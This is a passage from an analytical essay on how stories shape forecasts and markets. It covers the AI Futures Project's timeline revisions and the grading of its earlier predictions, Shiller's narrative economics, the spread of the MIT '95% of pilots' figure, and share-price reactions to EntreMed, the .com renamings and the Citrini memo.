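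The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the team's dates had moved earlier by April. New models had continued a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each accounts for roughly six months of a total shift of about a year and a half. New measurements justify the first change fairly directly, but the second is a personal judgement, which a compelling story could influence more easily.

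The team has been candid about judgements like this. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project described part of the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland as a "pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents are heading. In an August update, the project said that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. It also said it was more confident because several methods agreed, but one person had supplied the estimates for all of them, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would have been.

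The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling). They estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they called for AI companies to pause or slow frontier development.

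Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a multiplier of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. If the measurement is right, it is strong evidence against that model, and a large change of view is reasonable.

The measurement is uncertain, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Applying the same 80% share to the 1.4 figure gives an AI multiplier of only 1.3. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

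Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a multiplier of 1.7, the median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from workers' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The methods share assumptions and data, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks.

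Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved away from their story in 2025, when coding progress disappointed them, which they probably would not have done if they had simply fallen for it. But after two years of imagining an acceleration, they may still be quicker to see one in ambiguous data. Someone who had spent those two years arguing that AI would spread slowly would face the opposite risk.

### How the early predictions have fared

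The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at about 75% in a July update to the post, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the team says does not appear to have happened.

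The scenario was also far off on AI's speed-up of AI research, the quantity most important to its argument. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, this "uplift" was only 17% of its predicted level, and that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmarks and data centre construction. The AI Futures Project replied that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. It argued that progress since then had been real, though from a lower starting point. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the gap may since have closed, though it uses a different measure.

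The team did the grading itself, so it may have read qualitative claims generously. To its credit, it marked one prediction as easy because it was already true when the scenario came out. The August estimate left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench forecast, so it isn't strictly comparable with February's. Putting more weight on recent predictions is defensible, but it makes the apparent improvement less certain.

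Even a perfect record so far would be limited evidence for the scenario's dramatic second half. People who expect AI to change society slowly would also have predicted better coding agents, growing revenue and larger data centres in 2025, so most of these items do little to distinguish the two views. In February the team expected that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The measurements of research speed are more informative because a large acceleration would have been more surprising to people who expect slow change.

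### Uses that survive the experiments

Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. The last use follows from the conjunction rule. If a careful estimate gives one path to an outcome a 5% chance, the outcome must have at least a 5% chance. The 5% has to come from estimating the probability of each step and multiplying, since an impression of the whole story may already be inflated.

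Scenarios are also useful for testing plans. A government could ask whether its AI rules would still work if research accelerated sharply in 2027, or if adoption stayed slow for a decade. It could find that a reporting rule would be too slow in the first scenario without knowing which scenario is more likely. As Brookings warned, a single vivid future is a poor test, because a plan that suits it may fail in all the others.

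People can also measure progress against a dated scenario, as they have with *AI 2027*, which is an advantage over accounts that make no specific predictions. But the estimate of "75% of the predicted pace" only makes sense if AI is following the scenario's path at a different speed. If AI continues to improve quickly on checkable tasks but stalls on open-ended research, adjusting the speed won't make the scenario fit.

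Detailed scenarios are least reliable when readers judge how likely a future is by how convincing its story feels. Tetlock's exercise shows that adding more stories doesn't solve this, because people can raise the probability of one without lowering the others. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* and thinks a takeover of AI research by 2028 is 40% likely should therefore write down what happens in the other 60%. If those alternatives seem just as convincing and she wants to give them 80% in total, her estimates add up to 120% and she has to lower some of them. Dividing them all by 1.2 would put the takeover at 33%, though she may have better reasons to cut one more than the others.

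## How narratives spread and shape investment

Overestimating the chance that AI will take over AI research affects investment or policy only if many people make the same mistake and act on it. In *Narrative Economics*, the Yale economist Robert Shiller (2017) argued that this happens often, and that popular stories help cause booms and recessions. He suggests, for example, that stories of profiteering shopkeepers during the US depression of 1920–21 led consumers to put off purchases, partly out of anger and partly because they expected prices to fall.

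Shiller admitted that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that gloomy stories might simply result from recessions. Andre and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing evidence with inflation experiments in which giving people an explanation changed their expectations. The experiments didn't show that people then spent or invested differently.

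### The epidemic model

Shiller borrowed a model of disease that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population of *N* people into *S* susceptible people, who have not yet accepted a story, *I* infectives, who are telling it to others, and *R* recovered people, who have lost interest. The groups change over time as follows:

d*S*/d*t* = −*cSI*

d*I*/d*t* = *cSI* − *rI*

d*R*/d*t* = *rI*

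Here *c* is the contagion rate, which reflects how often a meeting between a teller and a listener wins the listener over, and *r* is the rate at which tellers lose interest. Each teller wins people over at the rate *cS*, so the number of tellers grows only while *cS* is greater than *r*. Among 100 people, nearly all of them susceptible at first, that requires *c*/*r* to be above about 0.01, which means each teller has to convince more than one person on average before losing interest.

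The table shows what happens when one person in a group of 100 starts telling a story. The last row is Shiller's own example, with *c* = 0.005 and *r* = 0.05.

| *c*/*r* | People each teller convinces at first | People who ever accept the story | Most people telling it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.014 | 1.4 | 53 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Almost 100 | 67 |

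Near the threshold, small differences in how contagious a story is have large effects on how far it spreads. A story that is twice as contagious can reach 80 people instead of 14, so two accounts of AI with similar appeal could end up with very different audiences.

In the model, a story can also rise and fall without any change in the evidence. In the last row, the number of tellers peaks when only ten susceptible people remain, then falls because the tellers run out of new listeners. If people talk less about an AI bubble this year than last, that alone is not a reason to think a bubble is less likely.

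### Why one story spreads and another doesn't

Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to government revenue. A tax rate of 0% raises nothing, and neither does a rate of 100%, because nobody would work. Revenue must therefore peak somewhere in between, and above that point a tax cut would raise more money. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew the curve on a napkin at a Washington dinner in 1974, though he later said he couldn't remember the event. The curve became famous only after the journalist Jude Wanniski described the scene in a 1978 article. The share of newspaper articles that mentioned it peaked in 1981 and then declined for years.

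The idea that high taxes discourage work was much older than the Laffer curve, but Shiller credits the story of Laffer drawing the curve on a napkin with making the idea contagious. The article that told the story also appeared shortly before Ronald Reagan campaigned on tax cuts, and one case can't separate the effect of the story from that of the campaign. The case more clearly shows how an argument can persuade people without giving them evidence. The curve has the same shape whether current taxes are above or below the rate that maximizes revenue, so it gives no evidence about which is true.

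The epidemic model can't predict which stories will succeed, because the only way to measure *c* is to watch a story spread. A researcher who chooses *c* and *r* afterwards can fit the model to an epidemic of any size and speed. A rise and fall in mentions doesn't show that a story is false. *Thought Viruses and Asset Prices* (2018) uses the same equations for investors who pass on genuine information, and they produce the same rise and fall. Counts of mentions also include those by critics, and leave out people who have stopped telling a story but still act on it.

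The comparison with disease also makes the spread seem more spontaneous than it often is. Shiller acknowledges that politicians and advertisers refine stories until one catches on. But *Narratives in economics* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that models in which a leader promotes a narrative until it reaches critical mass fit awkwardly with his account of how narratives form. AI companies, investors and campaigners all have reasons to promote particular narratives about AI, so how far a narrative spreads depends partly on its promoters' effort and money.

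### Optimism in company reports

To test Shiller's idea, Flynn and Sastry analysed about 100,000 annual reports that US public companies filed between 1995 and 2018, and a large set of earnings calls. They counted positive and negative words using a dictionary designed for finance, where a word such as "liability" has a technical meaning. They called a company optimistic in a given year if its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample.

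Optimistic companies increased their workforce by 3.6 percentage points more in a year than pessimistic ones, allowing for each company's usual growth and conditions in its industry that year. The gap was 2.5 points after adjustments for productivity and finances. Investment rose by a similar amount.

Optimism also appeared to spread. When the share of optimistic companies was 10 percentage points higher in one year, a company was 2.9 points more likely to be optimistic the next year. Adjusting for economic growth in the surrounding years gave estimates of 2.4 to 3.4 points, although the lowest could be due to chance.

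A wave of optimism passes the equivalent of the epidemic threshold if it sustains itself. Flynn and Sastry's estimates imply that about 56% of a wave survives each year, counting contagion, companies' tendency to keep their outlook and the extra growth that optimism brings. A 10-point rise in the share of optimists would therefore shrink to 5.6 points after one year and 3.1 after two. General optimism falls short of the threshold, but many of the more specific narratives they measured come close to it or pass it. The specific narratives include several that Shiller traced through American history, such as the fear that AI will replace almost all jobs. In a later summary, *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), Flynn and Sastry give new technologies as an example of a subject with especially volatile narratives.

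"The Macroeconomics of Narratives" estimates the effect of optimism on the whole economy by multiplying the 3.6-point hiring gap between optimistic companies and others by 1.96. The multiplier accounts for the demand that a company's expansion creates for what others sell. A 10-point fall in the share of optimistic companies then lowers output by about 0.7% (0.1 × 0.0355 × 1.96). By this estimate, the actual declines in optimism account for 32% of the output lost in the recession of the early 2000s and 18% of that lost in 2007–2009.

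These shares depend heavily on the multiplier. Flynn and Sastry also considered a value of 1.33, taken from other research, which would reduce the shares to about 21% and 12%. Using the 2.5-point hiring gap as well would lower them to about 15% and 9%.

### Does optimism reflect inside information?

The main objection is that managers' optimism may reflect things they know and researchers don't. A company that has just won a large contract will write a cheerful report and hire more people, but the report's tone won't have caused the hiring. However, optimistic companies later had lower profitability and stock returns, and their productivity didn't improve.

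Flynn and Sastry's comparison of later profits is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't adjust for how well each company had been doing. Companies tend to become optimistic after a good year, and an exceptional year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the managers believe. Part of the later decline in profits may therefore be a return to normal.

Their test of sales forecasts addresses the objection more directly, because well-informed managers should not overestimate sales on average. Optimistic companies were 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points more likely to forecast higher sales than they achieved. This supports the idea that their managers were mistaken, but the test uses only a few thousand observations, and the estimates are only about two standard errors from zero.

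Flynn and Sastry also examined changes in optimism after a chief executive died, fell ill or retired voluntarily, since these events rarely reflect a company's prospects. Optimism had a similar effect on hiring in these cases. But a new chief executive may change a company's strategy as well as its tone, so this doesn't completely isolate the effect of optimism.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that inside information explains the whole link between optimism and hiring. They provide weaker evidence that narratives are responsible. Counting positive words measures mood, and a company could be cheerful about AI, a new factory or its chief executive without sharing a causal account with anyone. *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews* (Taibi and Osterrieder, 2026) found that researchers on financial narratives often reduce them to sentiment or topics. *Belief Distortions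 and Unemployment Fluctuations* (Lee, 2025) provides separate evidence that mistaken expectations of future earnings drive hiring, but attributes the mistakes to overreaction to new information rather than to stories.

### How 5% of organisations became 95% of pilots

A single number can spread widely and lose its original meaning. A well-known example comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report compared general chatbots with tools built for a specific task, using interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects.

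| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |
| Succeeded, among those that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The widely cited 95% figure is the share of organisations that had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool. It includes the 40% that never investigated one and another 40% that investigated but ran no pilot. Among organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, 75% had not successfully implemented it, compared with 20% of those that piloted a chatbot.

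Even the 75% is uncertain. Success required users or executives to mention a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so the figure depends on what people said in interviews. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5% is only two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge complex systems. They report that large companies needed at least nine months to go from pilot to full implementation. They don't say how often other business software gets past a pilot, so readers can't tell from the paper whether AI does unusually badly.

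The distortion began in the report's summary, which says that 95% of organisations get "zero return" and that 5% of AI pilots extract millions in value. The table supports neither statement. Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't learn or remember, and recommended the kind of agents that Project NANDA's infrastructure supports. This gave them a reason to prefer a dramatic contrast, though it doesn't make them wrong.

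The number then changed further as journalists repeated it in August 2025:

- Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, an article for Fortune, ran under a headline saying that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. It gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, instead of 52 and 153.
- A day later, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) gave the correct sample sizes, but its title turned pilots into investments.
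- The following week, Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) restated the 5% as a success rate for investments.

An undated article, also titled *MIT report*, repeated Fortune's headline and sample sizes, so its author probably relied on the news story rather than the original.

Readers who saw several of these articles might have thought they confirmed one another, but they all relied on one small study. The study also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, which could have made an optimistic headline. Nobody has measured how much the 95% figure changed readers' beliefs or their companies' spending, so this case is better evidence of how a claim gets separated from its source than of how much harm that causes.

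### When a belief changes the outcome

Believing a claim about the future can sometimes make it true, unlike the claims in these articles, which were about the past. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called such a belief a **self-fulfilling prophecy**. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent makes depositors withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Reassurance can work in the same way. Shiller credits President Roosevelt's radio address of March 1933 with ending a national bank run, though Congress had also passed an emergency banking law a few days earlier.

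Researchers in the sociology of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, study how narratives about new technologies spread and shape investment. A laboratory promises a result to win funding, and the promise becomes a requirement. Rivals then make similar promises to avoid falling behind.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that became a shared target and helped bring about the progress it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published joint roadmaps that assumed similar progress would continue. Companies that made chip-printing machines could then invest in the next generation, expecting chip makers to be ready to use it, and chip makers could plan on having the machines. Physical limits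 still mattered, and by 2015 Intel's doublings were taking closer to two and a half years.

When expectations affect investment and investment affects the outcome, it is hard to tell whether a story has displaced evidence. Suppose an industry has an 80% chance of reaching a target if companies expect to reach it and invest accordingly, and a 20% chance if they don't. A forecast of either 80% or 20% would be well calibrated if companies believed it, so accuracy alone can't show which forecast the original evidence supported.

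The order of events helps show whether a narrative has displaced evidence. An investor who puts the chance of success at 80% before anyone else has committed money has gone further than the evidence warrants, unless she has good reason to think others will follow. Once suppliers start building factories, their spending is evidence, and a later investor who moves to 80% is responding to it correctly. The narrative caused both beliefs, but it displaced evidence only in the first case.

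Flynn and Sastry found that optimism was not self-fulfilling for individual companies, since those that expanded did no better than others. Their method can't show whether it was self-fulfilling for the economy as a whole, because comparing companies in the same industry and year cancels out any benefit they all share. In their model, unfounded optimism can leave people better off, by about as much as a 1.3% production subsidy would, because companies with market power would otherwise hire too few workers.

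Expectations of rapid AI progress could partly fulfil themselves by attracting funding for the data centres and researchers that make progress faster. But they can't ensure that customers will find the systems worth the price. An investor could therefore be right about what AI will be able to do, partly because so many others shared her view, and still lose money.

Warnings can instead prevent what they predict. *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and called for a slowdown. If companies listened, a forecast without that condition would count as wrong, even if it had correctly described where AI was heading. Nobody could judge the conditional forecast, because nobody would see what would have happened without the slowdown.

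## Whether stories move market prices

Share prices can react to a story within minutes, while a mistaken narrative can take a year to affect a company's hiring. Investors also lose money when they misjudge a story, so the stock market is a demanding test of whether stories displace evidence. Stories usually reach investors together with new information, which makes it hard to tell which of the two moved the price. The most useful cases are therefore those in which investors heard a story but learned almost nothing new.

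### Old news about a cancer drug

On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page article about experimental drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, held the rights to them. Its shares had closed at about $12 the previous Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, and they stayed above $30 for the next three weeks.

Huberman and Regev (2001) pointed out in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* that *Nature* had reported the results more than five months earlier, and that newspapers including the *Times* had covered them then. Other biotechnology shares rose along with EntreMed's.

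If EntreMed's entire value depended on the drugs working, and Friday's price reflected a 5% chance of success, then a price of $52 implied a chance of about 22%. Justifying that increase would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, and justifying even a price of $30 would take a ratio of about 2.7. The facts in the article were not new to anyone who had followed the research since November, so for those investors the ratio was 1.

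The article did contain some new information. Its place on the front page showed that the editors thought the research important, and it quoted prominent scientists. Investors may also have paid too little attention in November 1997, in which case $12 was too low and the article helped them notice evidence they had missed. Either way, the price was wrong for weeks or months, but narrative displaced evidence only if the price was too high after the article. In November 1998, the Wall Street Journal reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results, and the shares fell by about a quarter, to around $25, which was still twice their price before the Times article.

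### Companies that changed their names

Late in the 1990s boom, many companies added ".com" to their names. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, found that these companies' shares had **abnormal returns** (returns not explained by movements in the wider market) of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement of the name change. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and the shares did not drift back down afterwards.

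A new name could be a sign of a new strategy, which would be bigger news for a company with no internet business than for an established online shop. The similar gains therefore don't prove that investors were reacting to the label alone. Some of the ten days also came before the announcement, so part of the rise may have come before it, and companies may have renamed themselves when their shares were already climbing.

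Events after the crash of 2000 make these defences less convincing. In *The Game of the Name*, Rau and other researchers found that companies that removed ".com" from their names earned abnormal returns of about 70% over the sixty days around the announcement. Leaving a failing line of business can be good news too, but investors had rewarded the same label when the internet was fashionable. Rau concludes on his website that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the popular industry.

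### The Citrini episode

Citrini Research published its memo, labelled a scenario, on Sunday 22 February 2026. Besides the spiral of layoffs, the memo describes AI agents undercutting companies that earn fees as middlemen. Coding agents make delivery apps so easy to build that dozens of new ones draw drivers from DoorDash by paying them 90–95% of the delivery fee. Also in the scenario, software companies owned by private equity firms default on their loans, and well-paid borrowers who lose their jobs stop repaying their mortgages.

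US shares fell the next day. The table combines figures from Towfighi's *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*, Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), and Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk*.

| Index or company | Change on 23 February | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | Tariffs, fear of AI disruption |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.7% | Tariffs, fear of AI disruption |
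| KKR (private equity) | −8.9% | Memo |
| American Express | −7.2% | Memo |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Memo |
| Mastercard | Nearly −6% | Memo |
| IBM | −13.2% | Anthropic's post about old software |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | −9.8% | Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | Snowstorm |

Some accounts overstated the memo's effect. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) listed IBM and CrowdStrike among the shares that fell after the memo. But Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked IBM's fall to a blog post that Anthropic published that Monday. The post described how Claude Code could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use on IBM mainframes. IBM's 13% drop, which Thompson mentioned in connection with the memo, is therefore poor evidence of the memo's influence. The drop may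 still be evidence that stories move prices, because IBM had sold its own AI tool for converting COBOL since 2023, so the idea wasn't new. But investors could also have reasonably concluded that Anthropic's tool was better.

The wider market had other reasons to fall. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a replacement tariff of 10% that day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Choe, reporting for the Associated Press, attributed Monday's fall to tariffs and fears about AI and did not mention the memo. Investors were also worried about a possible conflict with Iran and about private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks).

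Fear of AI disruption was weeks old by then. *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Westbrook, 2026) reported that US software shares had already lost more than 20% that year. ThinkAdvisor reported that even small product launches, including a logistics tool from a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines, had shaken whole sectors.

### How large a fall would have been reasonable

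A small change in belief could explain the fall in the S&P 500, even if the memo caused all of it. In the memo, the index reaches almost 8,000 in October 2026 and then falls 38%, to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If investors otherwise expected the index to stay where it was, and cared only about the average outcome, a 1.04% fall means they raised their estimate of the scenario's probability by about 4 percentage points (1.04/28). Investors who had never considered the possibility could reasonably have given it that much weight.

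The share price falls of the companies in the memo are harder to explain this way. American Express fell about 6 percentage points more than the index. If the scenario would halve the company's value, investors would have had to raise the scenario's probability by about 12 percentage points to explain that gap. A smaller increase would be enough if they thought AI could hurt the company without causing a national crisis. Krugman made a similar distinction in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, where he found it possible that AI would badly disrupt middlemen like DoorDash but was sure that the memo was wrong about the wider economy.

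Finance experts couldn't agree on the right benchmark either. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reported a poll on whether an AI productivity boom in services over five years would substantially reduce the current market value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed. One respondent, Anil Kashyap, objected that the memo describes large organisations reacting far faster than they plausibly could.

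### Rebound and rebuttal

The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, recovering nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026*, 2026). It rose another 0.8% on Wednesday, erasing the rest of the loss (Choe, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon*, 2026).

The market's recovery within two days is weak evidence that the fall was an overreaction, because other news arrived at the same time. AMD, which makes AI chips, helped lead the market on Tuesday after announcing a large deal to supply Meta, and Nvidia led it on Wednesday. Gains in chip stocks don't contradict the memo, in which the owners of computing power become much richer at first. The index's recovery also doesn't show that American Express or DoorDash recovered, because a few large technology companies can lift the index while other stocks stay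 down.

Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, gave Citadel Securities' reply on the Tuesday. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Flight cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over the previous year and a survey in which daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He made two economic arguments:

- **Computing costs.** If companies automated work very quickly, demand for computing would push up its price. Once computing costs more than a worker for a given task, companies keep the worker.
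- **Spending.** Higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, which owners spend, invest or pay in tax. Total demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent almost nothing.

The job postings count against the memo's early timetable, in which layoffs begin in early 2026, but stable use of AI is also consistent with a spiral that starts later. The computing argument depends on prices, so it would fail if computing capacity grew faster than demand.

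Krugman accepted a version of the spending argument but named an exception. If the people and companies that lose from AI have large debts, they might cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but the mortgage and private credit defaults the memo describes depend on it. The size and distribution of those debts would therefore be better evidence about the risk of a spiral than another month of hiring figures.

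Flight's evidence was mostly public before the memo appeared, so he was offering investors a rival interpretation of known facts. If his reply helped prices recover, that would be further evidence that interpretation moves markets. However, his reply appeared on the same day as AMD's announcement, and the index figures cannot separate their effects.

### The comparison with 1938

Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio play of 30 October 1938, which presented *The War of the Worlds* as live news of a Martian invasion. He wrote that thousands of Americans panicked, and argued that both audiences were already anxious, the 1938 audience because of the Depression and the threat of war.

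Many historians doubt that the panic was widespread. In *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated it, partly because radio was taking their advertising. A ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households that evening and found that only 2% were listening to the programme. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that about six million people heard it and that more than a million were frightened. Pooley and Socolow object that he relied on surveys taken weeks after heavy press coverage and that being frightened is not the same as fleeing.

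The historians' doubts apply to 2026 because the account of a market panicking over a piece of fiction is itself an attractive story. People who remember Monday as the day the memo sank the Dow will probably overestimate its effect, as Small's list did. Krugman was more careful, writing only that the memo "may have played a role".

### Why investors may have been right

Defenders of market prices argue that prices combine information held by many people, and that anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading against it. If 100 investors misjudge the chance of an event by 20 percentage points each, in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by only 2 points (20/√100). If the same story also moves every estimate 4 points in one direction, averaging won't remove that error. The price will then be right only if better-informed investors bet enough money against the others.

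Betting against a frightening story is easier than betting against a hopeful one. An investor who thinks that fear has made American Express too cheap can buy the shares. If she thinks that EntreMed is too expensive, she has to borrow shares and sell them, and her losses grow without limit if the price keeps rising. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews models in which such obstacles leave optimists to set the price. Hopeful stories about a technology might therefore distort share prices for longer than alarming ones. EntreMed's long rise and the S&P 500's two-day fall fit this pattern, but two cases can't establish it.

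A story can also move prices without changing what anyone believes about AI. Suppose a fund manager thinks a software company is worth $100 a share but expects a viral essay to make other investors sell, pushing the price down to $92. She can profit by selling at $99 and buying the shares back after the price falls, and she may be right about both the other investors and the company. In this case the essay coordinates traders around a risk they already knew about. ThinkAdvisor quoted a similar explanation from Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, who said that investors had few strong convictions and wanted to get out of the way. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who thought an expensive market was looking for an excuse to fall.

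Another account explains booms and busts without Shiller's contagious stories, using only uncertainty and investors who learn. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year. If investors are sure that its profits will grow by 10% a year, they expect it to earn $259 million a year after ten years. If they think growth of 0% and of 20% equally likely, they expect $360 million, the average of $100 million and $619 million. The average growth rate is the same, but the company is worth more under uncertainty because fast growth compounds. If investors then learn that growth will be 0%, their forecast drops by 72%, even though the earlier forecast was reasonable given what they knew.

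Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi built a fuller version in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). At first, a new technology is so small that its failure would barely affect the economy, and investors can spread the risk across many other holdings. Good news raises expected profits and share prices. If the whole economy starts to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return for holding the risk. Share prices can then fall even while the technology is succeeding. In a standard formula, a share's price is its next dividend divided by the required return minus the dividend's growth rate. With a $2 dividend growing by 3% a year, a rise in the required return from 7% to 8% cuts the price from $50 to $40.

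In this model, investors can't predict the fall. The rise and fall look like a bubble only in hindsight, because people study the technologies that succeeded. Wang and Chen also cite Greenwood and colleagues, who found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't necessarily lead to lower average returns. This is what we would expect if buyers were taking a reasonable gamble.

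The weakness of this account is that researchers can't observe investors' uncertainty or the return they require, so they can choose values that fit almost any boom afterwards, just as a persuader can choose a narrative to fit known facts. The account also has trouble explaining price rises at individual companies. A repeated newspaper story didn't make EntreMed's drugs much more uncertain, and a new name didn't give a company with no internet business the chance of explosive growth. Uncertainty may explain much of the internet boom, but stories could still have determined which companies benefited.

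### What data would separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what they imply about the companies that the memo named, compared with similar companies that it didn't. The table assumes that the two groups were equally exposed to AI.

| Explanation of the fall | Named companies on 23 February | The following months | Investors' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo displaced evidence | Fell further than similar companies | Prices recover without news, and profits match those of similar companies | Readers think the scenario likelier than the evidence justifies |
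| The memo pointed out a real risk | Fell further | Prices stay lower, and profits lag | Readers think the scenario likelier, and events support them |
| The memo coordinated traders | Fell further, with heavy trading | Prices recover quickly | Views of AI stay the same, but readers expect others to sell |
| Uncertainty about AI increased | Fell about as much as similar companies | No predictable recovery | All investors expect a wider range of outcomes |

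The usual tool for this comparison is an **event study**, which estimates how a share price would have moved without the event and attributes the difference from its actual movement to the event. No published event study appears to have isolated the memo's effect, and doing so well would be difficult. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the standard estimates are inaccurate when the model of normal returns is wrong, as it almost always is. The error is worst in volatile periods, when the timing of the event depends on market conditions, and over long horizons. The memo appeared during a volatile month, it was written while fear of AI was already growing, and tracing a recovery in share prices takes months.

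Noise also makes a recovery hard to detect. If a share's price typically moves by 2% a day, it will typically move by about 15% over sixty trading days (2 × √60). Averaging ten companies whose movements are independent reduces this to about 5%, so researchers could easily miss a recovery from a 6% fall. Shares in the same industry tend to move together, so averaging them reduces the noise less. Journalists tend to report the largest falls, so a fair test would have to include every company in the memo.

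The timing of the falls could help separate the memo's effect from that of the tariffs. The memo and the tariff announcement both came out over the weekend, while US markets were closed, and Choe reported that US shares were briefly higher on Monday morning. If the named companies' shares began to fall only as the memo spread online, that would suggest the memo, rather than the tariffs, caused the fall. Records of individual trades could show whether the selling came from a few large funds or many small investors. To learn about beliefs, researchers could give the memo to a random half of a group of fund managers, then ask all of them how likely they think the scenario is and how much they expect other investors to sell.

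Even a lasting fall wouldn't prove that investors had judged the risk correctly. EntreMed's shares stayed high for months after an article with little new in it, so buying them wouldn't count as a mistake under a test based only on quick reversals.

### What AI valuations reveal about beliefs

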